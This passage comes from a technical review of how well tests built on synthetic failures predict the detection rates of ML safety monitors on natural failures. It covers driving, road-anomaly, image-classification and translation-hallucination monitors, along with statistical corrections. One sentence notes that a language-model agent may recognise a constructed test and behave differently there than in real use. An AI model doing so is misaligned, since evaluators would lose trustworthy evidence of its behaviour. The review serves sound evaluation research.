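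One such filter, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns from the same pictures as the classifier, so it should reconstruct similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle rejects a picture if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Developers set this threshold by choosing what share of ordinary pictures they are willing to reject.

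Riccio and Tonella report that SelfOracle and a similar filter matched people's judgments 78% of the time on average. That average overstates how well the filters found invalid pictures. SelfOracle rejected only 29 of the 95 pictures that pairs of assessors agreed were invalid. All 29 were black-and-white house numbers made by DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's valid house numbers.

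A stricter threshold might have caught more of these, since Riccio and Tonella allowed SelfOracle to reject only 0.01% of ordinary pictures. But the threshold can't explain why SelfOracle accepted all 18 of DeepXplore's invalid handwritten digits and rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones, apparently because of noise in the normally black background.

These errors show why a learned filter can have the same weaknesses as the network under test. Both learn patterns from the same pictures, and neither necessarily learns what makes a scene meaningful. On ImageNet, the filters accepted incoherent patchworks that Sinvad had assembled from small features, because the filters could reconstruct those features. If the training data contain no wheelchair users, the network may miss a wheelchair user while the filter rejects the picture as implausible, and the developers would then discard a failure they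 need to find.

Filtering can also make a test of a monitor circular. Researchers originally designed SelfOracle to monitor self-driving cars. If developers use it to remove unfamiliar pictures and then test a similar monitor on the rest, they have removed most of the failures the monitor could catch. The measured detection rate will be too low, even if the monitor would work well on unfamiliar scenes on the road.

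Human checks reduce these problems. Ghobari and colleagues train a classifier on 13 measures of how an altered picture differs from the original, and ask a person to judge the pairs it is unsure about. Its accuracy averaged 97%, higher than that of filters using a single measure. But the method needs an original for comparison, and people still have to decide what is plausible where the system will operate.

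Developers should also measure how often their filter is wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies altered pictures used for training and recommends that people check a random sample of those the filter accepts. If five of 100 sampled pictures are invalid, developers can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of all accepted pictures are invalid. They would also have to check rejected pictures to find out how many useful cases the filter discards.

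Language-model agents pose a further problem, because an agent that recognises a constructed test may behave differently in it than in real use.

### Whether the test shows how often the failure occurs

Even if every generated case is valid and plausible, the share that ends in failure is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in service. Generators are designed to select situations likely to cause failures, so a better generator finds more failures even though the system is no less safe.

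Naziri and Stocco compared two ways to choose near misses. Foresee found 0.34 collisions per near miss for InterFuser when it used its risk ranking, and 0.09 when it took nearby road users in the order they appeared. The apparent failure rate differed almost fourfold, although the driving system, the town and the kinds of alteration were the same.

The search method also changes the mix of failures. The table compares both methods with an exhaustive search that created a clip around every second of each drive except the first few seconds.

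| Situation | Order of appearance | Risk ranking | Every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users cross in front of the car | 23% | 14% | 15% |
| An obstacle appears after a turn | 27% | 42% | 33% |
| Other vehicles run a red light | 10% | 24% | 29% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| The car turns right into crossing traffic | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Collisions found | 30 | about 94 | about 233 |

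A monitor that catches every failure except those in which another vehicle runs a red light would have a detection rate of 90%, 76% or 71%, depending on the search. The exhaustive search doesn't give the true rate either. Its clips overlap, so it can count one near miss several times, and all the drives come from situations that the simulator's developers chose for their difficulty.

In principle, developers can correct for the search by weighting each case. Let s(x) be the probability that the search selects case x, p(x) the probability that the case occurs in service, and f(x) equal 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in service is then

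$$\sum_x p(x)f(x) = \sum_x s(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}\,f(x)$$

If a certain swerve makes up one in ten test cases but only one in a million situations on the road, each failure it causes should have a weight of 0.00001. But developers rarely know p(x), and s(x) is hard to calculate when the search learns from earlier results. The formula also requires the search to have some chance of selecting every case that can cause a failure. Foresee covers only moments when another vehicle comes within 10 metres or a pedestrian within 50, so no weighting can account for a car that hits a pole on an empty road.

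A search that finds no more failures is also weak evidence that none remain. DriveFuzz, another generator, found 33 failures of InterFuser in two rounds. Foresee then found 31 more on routes where DriveFuzz had found none.

A single valid case can still settle some questions, regardless of how often it occurs. If the simulator represents the situation accurately enough, one collision proves that the driving system can fail in that way. If the monitor raises no alarm, the case also disproves any claim that the monitor catches every such failure.

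### Starting from errors that people have observed

Developers can make generated cases more relevant by basing them on errors that have already happened. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test language models on questions that people find easy.

The test started from mistakes that users had shared on social media after new models were released. Researchers expanded these into 500 trial questions and identified 23 separate skills, such as counting objects. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and people found the question easy and a wrong answer surprising. The finished test contains 544 questions in groups of four, each with one of these questions and three close variants.

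The variants help show whether a model has mastered a task. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

Observed errors are good evidence that a type of failure occurs in real use, and easy questions reduce the risk of wrong reference answers. But the test doesn't measure how often models fail. Users are more likely to share an absurd mistake than a dull one, and Kelly and colleagues selected surprising failures and discarded questions that all five models answered correctly every time.

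The same approach could help test a pedestrian detector's monitor. If the detector misses someone carrying an umbrella, developers can recreate the scene and vary the umbrella's angle, the distance and the light. They would have to check that the detector still misses the person in each version, then test whether the monitor reacts to all of these misses or only to the original. They should not treat the variants as independent failures. If they make 50 versions of the umbrella case and five of another recorded miss, a simple count gives the umbrella case ten times as much weight, even though the detector made each mistake once.

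## Monitors tested on both synthetic and natural failures

Most comparisons of synthetic and natural failures measure how a network fails but do not test a monitor. A few studies have run the same monitors on both kinds of failure. These studies give the most direct evidence on the resemblance error, the part of the gap that arises when a monitor detects synthetic and natural failures at different rates.

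### How the studies score a monitor

A monitor usually gives each output a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance over many thresholds, using one of three measures:

- The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.
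- Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the failures.
- The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the failures.

A monitor in a car would use a fixed threshold, and none of these three measures is the detection rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose a monitor gives pasted objects a score of 0.8 and their surroundings 0.4, but gives real debris 0.3 and its surroundings 0.1. It separates objects from surroundings perfectly in both sets, so all three measures are perfect. But with a threshold of 0.6, chosen on the pasted objects, it would detect none of the real debris. Equal results on these measures for synthetic and natural failures therefore don't guarantee equal detection rates.

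### Pasted objects and real road debris

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tested monitors for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car or one of 16 other classes. The network has no class for a dog or a lost tyre, so it gives them one of its existing labels. In one example, it labels a tiger as a person with high confidence. The monitor should give high scores to the pixels of such objects and low scores to the rest of the scene.

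To make synthetic failures, the researchers cut animals, boats, chairs and other objects out of photographs and pasted them into pictures from Cityscapes. They adjusted the objects to suit the new picture but didn't correct shadows or lighting, which would have required 3D models. This collection is called Static. Two more collections, from March and June 2019, use objects from the web. For the June edition, they improved the pasting, for example by adding motion blur and position-dependent blur, and changed how they matched the objects' colours to the picture.

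The real failures come from Lost & Found, a collection of road hazards recorded with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. The table gives the false-alarm rate at 95% detection for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Static | March | June | Real debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 39.8% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Extra class for unknown objects | 19.4% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
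| Bayesian DeepLab (random dropout) | 15.5% | 15.9% | 15.3% | 38.5% |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 84.6% | 93.6% | 78.2% | 47.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.2% | 13.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Density, weighted layers | 13.4% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Density, minimum over layers | 17.4% | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |

Softmax confidence is the probability the network assigns to its answer. The density detectors learn what the network's internal activity looks like in ordinary street scenes and give a high score to activity that would be unlikely there. The version in the last row flags a pixel only if its activity is unlikely in every layer the detector examines.

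That version had the highest average precision of the 11 detectors on Static, so a developer relying on this test would have chosen it. It came fifth on the real debris, where its false-alarm rate rose from 17.4% to 47.2%. That was slightly higher than the rate for softmax confidence, the simplest detector in the comparison.

#### Differences that have nothing to do with pasting

Average precision exaggerates the gap because it depends on how much of the image the foreign objects fill. They make up 2.5% of the pixels in Static and 0.3% in the real set. Suppose a detector catches half of the foreign pixels and falsely flags 1% of the other pixels in both sets. Per 100,000 pixels of Static, it makes 1,250 correct alarms and 975 false ones, so 56% of its alarms are correct. In the real set, it makes 150 correct alarms and 997 false ones, so only 13% are correct. Part of the density detector's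 fall in average precision, from 62.1 to 4.3, would therefore have occurred even if it had responded identically to both kinds of object.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection doesn't depend on how many pixels are foreign, but two other differences affect it. Most of the real objects are very small. The real pictures also show residential streets, industrial areas and car parks that look unlike Cityscapes, and some detectors raised many false alarms there. The rise from 17.4% to 47.2% therefore combines the effects of real objects, small objects and unfamiliar places.

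The March and June editions can be compared more directly, because the underlying pictures came from the same source and the foreign objects filled about the same share of them. Yet the average precision of the density detector with the minimum rule fell from 78.9 in March to 41.9 in June. All five detectors that examine internal activity scored lower in June, while the other six scored slightly or much higher. If the new objects had simply been harder to detect, the other six should have scored lower too. The improved pasting probably removed traces that the five had been reacting to, and Blum and colleagues also take the drop as a sign that these detectors are sensitive to visual appearance.

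For the detectors that examine internal activity, results on the June edition were also much closer to those on the real debris, with false-alarm rates differing by at most about 3 percentage points. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two sets have different scenery. Better pasting did not bring the results closer for Bayesian DeepLab, which switches off random neurons and measures how much the answer varies. Its false-alarm rate was about 15% on all three pasted sets and 38.5% on the real one.

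Dirichlet DeepLab did better on the real objects than on Static, with an average precision of 34.3 compared with 31.3, even though the real objects fill far less of the picture. It is designed to separate uncertainty about an unfamiliar input from uncertainty between known classes, and Blum and colleagues' example pictures suggest that it was better at telling foreign objects from unfamiliar streets. A developer using Static alone would have rejected it, because its false-alarm rate there was 84.6%. Its rate on the real objects was 47.4%, which is still far too high to be usable, and the retraining the method needs makes the network less accurate at labelling the scene.

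### Newer detectors of unknown objects

Detectors have improved greatly since 2019, and for some the gap has nearly disappeared. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector that scores individual pixels with one that finds whole objects, and uses different alarm thresholds inside and outside the objects. The table compares its average precision with that of earlier detectors.

| Detector | Pasted objects | Real debris |
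|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.4 | 56.6 |
| PEBAL | 92.1 | 58.8 |
| RPL | 92.5 | 70.6 |
| OoDDINO | 95.3 | 93.1 |

Of the nine detectors that Liu and colleagues list, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance did better on real debris than on pasted objects. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal activity is from its usual pattern. The other seven detectors, including OoDDINO, did better on pasted objects. PEBAL and RPL have nearly the same score on the pasted set but differ by about 12 points on the real one.

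OoDDINO's nearly equal scores are good evidence that a detector can do well on both sets, especially since Liu and colleagues trained it on synthetic data. But the comparison is small. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) explains that researchers have the correct answers only for the validation pictures, 30 with pasted objects and 100 with real ones. The organisers withhold the answers for the test pictures, 1,000 with pasted objects and 275 with real ones.

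The gap remains for at least one recent detector. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 98.0 on pasted objects and 77.8 on real debris. Its score on pasted objects was a new record, but the older detector PixOOD reaches 93.6 on the real debris. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that detectors trained with examples of foreign objects dominate the Static set and attributes this to the set's pasted objects. This is plausible, because a detector trained on pasted objects can learn to recognise the pasting.

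Testing on pasted objects can also understate a detector's improvement. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), a new detector improved on its predecessor, Mask2Anomaly, by only 0.4 points on the pasted set, Static, where the area under the ROC curve (×100) rose from 98.3 to 98.7. On real debris, the same measure rose by 2.4 points, and average precision rose from 46.0 to 69.5. Mask2Anomaly's score on Static was already so close to perfect that there was little room for improvement.

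#### Real collections disagree too

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, argue that pasted objects are neither realistic nor representative of what can happen on a road, and that Lost & Found lacks variety. The part of Lost & Found that Fishyscapes uses for validation covers 12 scenes and 7 kinds of object, and the average object fills 0.13% of the picture. Chan and colleagues collected 100 photographs from the web, now called AnomalyTrack. Each shows a different scene, and the collection includes 26 kinds of object that fill 4% of the picture on average. A companion collection, ObstacleTrack, shows mostly small obstacles on the road.

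Liu and colleagues report false-alarm rates at 95% detection on both tracks and on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs that overlaps with AnomalyTrack.

| Detector | Pasted objects | Lost & Found | ObstacleTrack | AnomalyTrack | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 40.8% | 44.6% |
| RPL | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 17.7% |
| OoDDINO with RPL | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

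PEBAL raises about three times as many false alarms on Lost & Found as on pasted objects, but nearly 30 times as many on RoadAnomaly. Its false-alarm rate therefore differs more between the two real collections than between Lost & Found and the pasted set. OoDDINO does better on Lost & Found than on pasted objects but much worse on AnomalyTrack, so whether it appears to do better on real objects depends on which collection the developer uses.

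A monitor that passes a check on one real collection may therefore fail on another. None of these sets is a representative sample of what a fleet of cars encounters, so testing on them can show whether a monitor responds to real objects, but not what share of real dangerous failures it would catch.

### Ordinary mistakes, corruptions and natural subgroups

Fishyscapes counts only foreign objects as failures. If the network labels a pavement as road and the detector flags the mistake, the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm. Blum and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on mislabelled pixels in other street scenes, including foggy ones.

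How the detectors compare depends on the type of failure. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, and the nearest-neighbour detector can both monitor the same unmodified network. On objects pasted into Static, the nearest-neighbour detector did far better, with an average precision of 44.0 against 15.4 for softmax entropy. On ordinary mistakes, where the network mislabelled pixels, the two were nearly equal, at 68.0 and 68.4 respectively.

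Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, made a broader comparison with image classifiers. Like Ferreira and colleagues, they judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch and not by how well they recognise unusual images. They used ordinary test images and three kinds of change:

- artificial corruptions from the Hendrycks and Dietterich family, at five strengths
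- new subgroups of a known class, as when a classifier has learned "tree" from oaks and pines and then meets a willow
- objects from entirely new classes

The subgroup images are unaltered photographs, so they are closer to natural failures than the corrupted images are. However, the researchers sometimes created the gap by withholding a subgroup from training.

Their score is the error rate among the answers that the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds and multiplied by 1,000. Suppose a monitor ranks four answers from most to least trustworthy and only the third is wrong. As the monitor accepts one, two, three and all four answers, the error rate is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the score is 146. If it had ranked the wrong answer last, the score would be 63. Lower scores are better, and a more accurate classifier also lowers the score because it makes fewer mistakes.

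No monitor from the literature consistently beat softmax confidence. Softmax confidence, with or without random dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images, corruptions and subgroups. Monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs beat it only on new classes, and mostly when the new images were very different from the training images.

Eleven monitors of a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, have published scores on both artificial corruptions and subgroups of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The two tests ranked the monitors in a similar order, and only two neighbouring monitors clearly swapped places. This is some of the best evidence that a synthetic test can rank monitors correctly. But several of the monitors are variants of the same dropout method, which also makes the classifier more accurate, so part of the agreement reflects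 the quality of the classifier rather than the monitor.

The ranking did not carry over to every kind of natural image. On CIFAR-100's corruptions, the best monitor was a variant of softmax confidence for a network trained with a special loss function. It scored 268, compared with 289 for plain softmax confidence (lower is better). On microscope images of tissue from an unfamiliar source, it scored 273, compared with 143 for plain softmax confidence. These results varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs. The two sets also contain different types of picture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using artificial corruptions.

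A comparison within CIFAR-100 avoids that problem. It uses a vision transformer, a newer type of network, which was first trained on a larger dataset.

| Monitor | Corruptions | New subgroups | New classes from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.0 | 70.0 | 238 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.4 | 158 | 219 |

Mahalanobis distance is about 21% worse than softmax confidence on corruptions, 126% worse on new subgroups and 8% better on new classes. A developer who tested only on corruptions would correctly choose softmax confidence for new subgroups but greatly underestimate its advantage there. Testing only on new classes would lead them to choose Mahalanobis distance, the worse monitor for new subgroups. An image from a new subgroup, such as a willow when the network was trained on other trees, probably produces internal activity similar to theirs even when the network misclassifies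 it, so Mahalanobis distance would have little to detect.

Technical details can change a monitor's score as much as the choice of failures. Computers often round very confident softmax values to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On CIFAR-10, storing the vision transformer's outputs with the usual 32-bit precision lowered the area under the ROC curve for softmax confidence from 0.949 to 0.859. This rounding might therefore explain why a new monitor scored slightly better than softmax confidence in any given comparison.

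### Driving monitors without a natural comparison

Monitors for self-driving cars often score well on synthetic failures but have no results on natural failures for comparison. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested several monitors on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the road. Some happened in moderate or extreme simulated weather, and the rest happened in sunshine with mutants from DeepCrime, which plants faults before training.

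They report a combined score called F<sub>3</sub>. If P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the detection rate, then

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

F<sub>3</sub> gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. A monitor that detects 94% of failures scores about 67% even if only 19% of its alarms are correct. F<sub>3</sub> is therefore a poor substitute for reporting the detection rate and the share of correct alarms separately.

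The best monitor, with an average F<sub>3</sub> of 94%, was an ensemble of 50 networks that raises an alarm when their steering outputs differ. The table compares its detection rates with those of two older monitors. SelfOracle, the autoencoder that some developers use to filter generated pictures, checks for unfamiliar images. ThirdEye examines which parts of the image the steering network relies on.

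| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% |

SelfOracle catches at least as many failures in bad weather as the other older monitor, with far fewer false alarms, but it misses 43% of the mutants' failures. SelfOracle looks for unfamiliar images, and the mutants fail on familiar sunny roads, so there is less for it to detect.

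A monitor's average detection rate depends on the mix of the three groups. If 80% of failures in service resembled those in extreme weather and the other two groups contributed 10% each, SelfOracle would detect about 90% of failures. If the mutants' group made up 80% instead, it would detect about 64%. The ensemble would detect 98% with the first mix and 93% with the second, because its detection rates are similar in all three groups. This makes the ensemble the safer choice when nobody knows the mix, provided its detection rates hold outside the simulator.

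The 94% is probably optimistic even for the simulator. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best results on these same failures. The figure is also an average over warnings given one, two and three seconds before a failure. Earlier work suggests that three seconds is enough to avoid the failure at the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble caught 84% of failures overall and 70% of those in moderate weather.

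For the mutants, Grewal and colleagues reused recordings of earlier drives and trained new, sound networks to measure uncertainty. The ensemble therefore measured the uncertainty of these new networks, not of the faulty network that left the road. Its uncertainty may have risen because the view from a car already drifting out of its lane was unusual. A monitor that relied on the faulty network's own uncertainty might do worse, because that network could have low uncertainty even when it was wrong.

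Grewal and colleagues leave tests on physical cars to future work. Stocco and colleagues found higher uncertainty on their physical car, which suggests that a threshold chosen in the simulator would cause more false alarms outside it. Whether the detection rate would rise or fall is unknown, and showing that 94% is an overstatement would require tests on natural failures.

### Induced and natural translation errors

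Machine translation allows a more complete comparison because people can read a translation and mark its errors. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) studied two serious kinds of error. A hallucination contains information completely unrelated to the original text, and an omission leaves out some of the original. Professional translators annotated output from NLLB-200, a multilingual system, in 18 translation directions, including Spanish to English and English to Yoruba.

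The researchers then damaged the same system to produce more errors, multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. The system uses these layers to draw on the original text as it writes a translation, so the change makes the translation depend less on the original. This is in effect a mutation made after training. The researchers annotated the resulting errors by the same rules as the natural ones.

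Their score is the share of pairs that a detector ranks correctly by severity, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, induced | Change | Omissions, natural | Omissions, induced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.83 | +0.09 | 0.48 | 0.51 | +0.03 |
| ALTI<sup>T</sup> | 0.58 | 0.69 | +0.11 | 0.77 | 0.62 | −0.15 |
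| Attn-OT | 0.53 | 0.61 | +0.08 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.76 | +0.01 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.04 |

Five of the eight detectors scored higher on induced hallucinations than on natural ones, and three scored lower. For omissions, three scored higher on induced errors and five scored lower. The average over all eight was 0.02 higher on induced hallucinations and 0.02 lower on induced omissions. Individual detectors' scores differed by as much as 0.15, so the averages alone make induced errors look like a better proxy for natural ones than they are.

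The best detector also differed between natural and induced errors. Seq-Logprob, which measures the probability the system assigned to its own translation, was best on natural hallucinations but fourth on induced ones, where ALTI moved up from fifth to first. A developer who chose ALTI based on the induced errors would get 0.74 on natural hallucinations instead of 0.79 with Seq-Logprob. The loss would be larger for omissions, because XNLI beat ALTI<sup>T</sup> on induced omissions but scored only 0.65 on natural ones, compared with 0.77 for ALTI<sup>T</sup>.

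The way the researchers made the errors plausibly explains some of these changes. ALTI measures how much each translated word depends on the original text, and damping cross-attention reduces that dependence, so ALTI may partly be detecting the damage rather than the hallucination. Seq-Logprob may instead have lost some of its signal, because Dale and colleagues chose the factor of 0.3 to make the damaged system's average Seq-Logprob match that of reference translations.

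A different mix of errors doesn't explain the changes, which remained when Dale and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each type of error from each source and translation direction. ALTI scored 0.77 on natural hallucinations and 0.83 on induced ones, while Seq-Logprob scored 0.81 on natural ones and 0.76 on induced ones. The differences therefore look like a resemblance error, though chance could explain the smaller ones because each direction had 144 to 197 annotated translations.

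The natural errors are not a random sample either. Serious errors are rare, so the researchers used several of the detectors to find translations likely to be wrong, and added others at random. This may favour the detectors they used, and it means the mix of errors differs from what users would see.

Attn-OT looks for unusual attention patterns. It did well on natural hallucinations in an earlier set of German-to-English translations but scored close to chance here. As with PEBAL on road scenes, its result on one natural collection did not hold on another.

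#### Symptoms that carried over

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, had more success with synthetic errors. They left the translation system intact and altered its input sentences by deleting letters, capitalising words or adding a random word at the start. From 50,000 sentence pairs, they collected 2,200 cases in which the system translated the original sentence reasonably well but produced something almost entirely different for the altered one.

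They then compared how much each word of the original contributed to the good and bad translations. In the bad ones, the system tended to rely on a few words, and on the same ones from one step to the next. For fluent hallucinations, this reliance on the same words was more than two standard deviations higher than for good translations.

Xu and colleagues used these symptoms to design a detector and tested it on hallucinations that people had identified in natural English-to-Chinese and German-to-English translations. It outperformed detectors based on estimates of translation quality. It was also more accurate than detectors based on large pre-trained models, and was more robust on unfamiliar kinds of text.

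This is evidence in favour of synthetic failures, because symptoms found in them also helped detect natural ones. But finding a symptom is easier than estimating a detection rate. A detector based on a symptom that appears in 95% of synthetic hallucinations and 60% of natural ones could still be the best available, even though its detection rate on synthetic hallucinations would overstate its rate on natural ones.

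The selection rule also favours extreme cases, since it keeps only bad translations that share almost no wording with the good one. The natural errors studied by Dale and colleagues include partial hallucinations, in which most of the translation is right. These are harder to detect and may not show a symptom of complete detachment from the original.

Different ways of causing hallucinations can produce opposite symptoms. According to Xu and colleagues, Voita and colleagues made a system continue from a random beginning and found that it relied less on the original text. When Xu and colleagues used altered sentences, they found that the system relied on the original slightly more. Damping cross-attention weakens the influence of the original by design. A monitor that raises an alarm when this influence is low would probably do well on systems damaged in this way and badly on misspelled sentences,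 and neither result alone would predict its performance on natural hallucinations.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists how monitors' scores differed between manufactured and natural failures. "Overstated" means that a monitor looked better on the manufactured ones.

| Study | Manufactured failures | Natural comparison | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Objects pasted into street scenes | Real road debris in other streets | Overstated for nearly all detectors, partly because of object size and scenery; understated for Dirichlet DeepLab |
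| Liu and colleagues | Pasted objects, 30 pictures | Real road debris, 100 pictures | Average precision overstated for seven of nine detectors, though by only 2 points for OoDDINO; understated for two |
| *LARAD* | Pasted objects | Real road debris | Average precision overstated by 20 points |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Artificial corruptions | New subgroups in unaltered photographs | Nearly the same ranking for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100; weakness of Mahalanobis distance understated |
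| Grewal and colleagues | Simulated weather and mutants | None | Unknown |
| Dale and colleagues, hallucinations | Translations with damped cross-attention | Annotated translations from the intact system | Overstated for five detectors, understated for three |
| Dale and colleagues, omissions | Translations with damped cross-attention | Annotated translations from the intact system | Overstated for three detectors, understated for five |
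| Xu and colleagues | Translations of altered sentences | Annotated translations of natural sentences | Symptoms carried over; size of the gap unknown |

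## Using natural failures to correct the estimate

Even a few dozen natural failures can set a lower limit on a monitor's coverage without any synthetic ones, and can show how far off a synthetic detection rate is. Both uses depend on how the developers found the failures, because the easiest ones to collect are often those the monitor caught.

### Bounding coverage directly

Suppose a monitor detects all of n natural failures, drawn independently and at random from those in service. If its coverage were c, the probability of this result would be cⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of c that makes this probability 5%:

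$$c_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the monitor detects all 30 of 30 failures, the lower bound on its coverage is 90.5%. To show 99% coverage, it has to detect 299 failures out of 299. A pedestrian detector with one dangerous miss every 10,000 hours would need about three million hours to produce 299 failures. If one of the 30 failures goes undetected, the bound falls to 85%, and showing 99% coverage with one undetected failure takes 473 failures.

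The formula assumes independent failures. If the 30 failures are three video frames from each of ten encounters, they may be little stronger evidence than ten detections out of ten, which gives a bound of 74%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives more cautious bounds for correlated tests. These bounds also require each test case to be as likely in the test as in real operation.

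Safety arguments may demand more than 95% confidence. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector whose monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. At 99.99% confidence, the data support only the claim that the monitor catches at least about 30% of failures.

### Reweighting the synthetic classes

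In the earlier worked example, the developers measured a detection rate of 95.5% on synthetic failures, while coverage was 59.5%. Suppose they now collect 100 natural failures at random and find that blur caused 10, fog 10 and darkness 30, while the other 50 occurred on clear images. Reweighting the results for blur, fog and darkness to match these shares again gives 92.6%, which closes only 2.9 points of the 36-point gap. Of the remaining 33.1 points, 13.6 arise because the synthetic failures are too easy for the monitor to detect, and 19.5 because the synthetic set has no failures on clear images.

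The most useful result is the count of 50 clear images, from which the developers learn that their test left out half of all failures. Reweighting can't supply a detection rate for that half, and it becomes unreliable when a class that is common among natural failures is rare in the test. If the 1,000 synthetic failures had included ten clear images, half of the estimate would have depended on those ten.

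The shares also need updating. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a procedure in which testers revise the shares when the operating environment changes, then add tests where the result is most sensitive to the change.

The developers can also run the monitor on the 100 natural failures. It would detect about 60, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70% for the detection rate. The interval is wide, but it rules out 95.5% and doesn't depend on any synthetic failure.

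### Comparing matched cases

Developers can find out how much easier the synthetic failures are by making a synthetic version of each natural one. If a detector misses a pedestrian at night, they could film the same scene by day and darken it digitally. Suppose they do this for 50 such failures, and the detector misses the pedestrian in both versions every time.

| | Monitor detects natural version | Monitor misses natural version |
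|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects synthetic version | 33 | 12 |
| Monitor misses synthetic version | 2 | 3 |

The monitor detects 90% of the synthetic versions and 70% of the natural ones, a difference of 20 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

Suppose a new monitor detects 94% of synthetic failures in darkness, and the developers have no new natural failures. If its detection rate is 20 points lower on natural failures, as the old monitor's was, it detects 74% of them. But the old monitor also missed natural failures at three times the rate of synthetic ones, 30% against 10%. If that ratio stays the same instead, the new monitor misses 18% of natural failures and detects 82%. The 50 pairs can't show whether either assumption is right.

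*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) makes such an assumption explicit. It estimates the gap between real and synthetic data on some tasks and applies that estimate to a new task, assuming that the tasks are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new task is no more likely than any earlier one to have the largest gap. If developers had measured the gap for 19 earlier monitors, the twentieth would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest gap. With only one earlier monitor, the chance would be 1 in 2. The assumption is hard to defend if the developers have since trained the new monitor on artificial darkness, because the monitor may have improved much more on synthetic images than on real ones.

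Matching also leaves some failures out. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the synthetic version, the monitor has no failure to detect, and the pair can't be used in the comparison. The correction therefore applies only to natural failures that the developers can reproduce. In Stocco and colleagues' experiment with a small car, simulation failed to reproduce 12% of the physical failures.

### Combining a large synthetic sample with a small natural one

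Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a general method for combining a few true measurements with many cheap predictions. To apply it to a monitor, let Y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the monitor detects natural failure i and 0 if it doesn't. Let f<sub>i</sub> be the result for the synthetic version of that failure, and f̃<sub>j</sub> the results for N further synthetic failures that have no natural counterpart. The estimate is

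$$\widehat{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the detection rate on the large synthetic sample, and the second is the average correction from the matched pairs. If the monitor from the 50 pairs detects 92% of 5,000 further synthetic failures in darkness, the estimate for darkness is 92% − 20%, or 72%.

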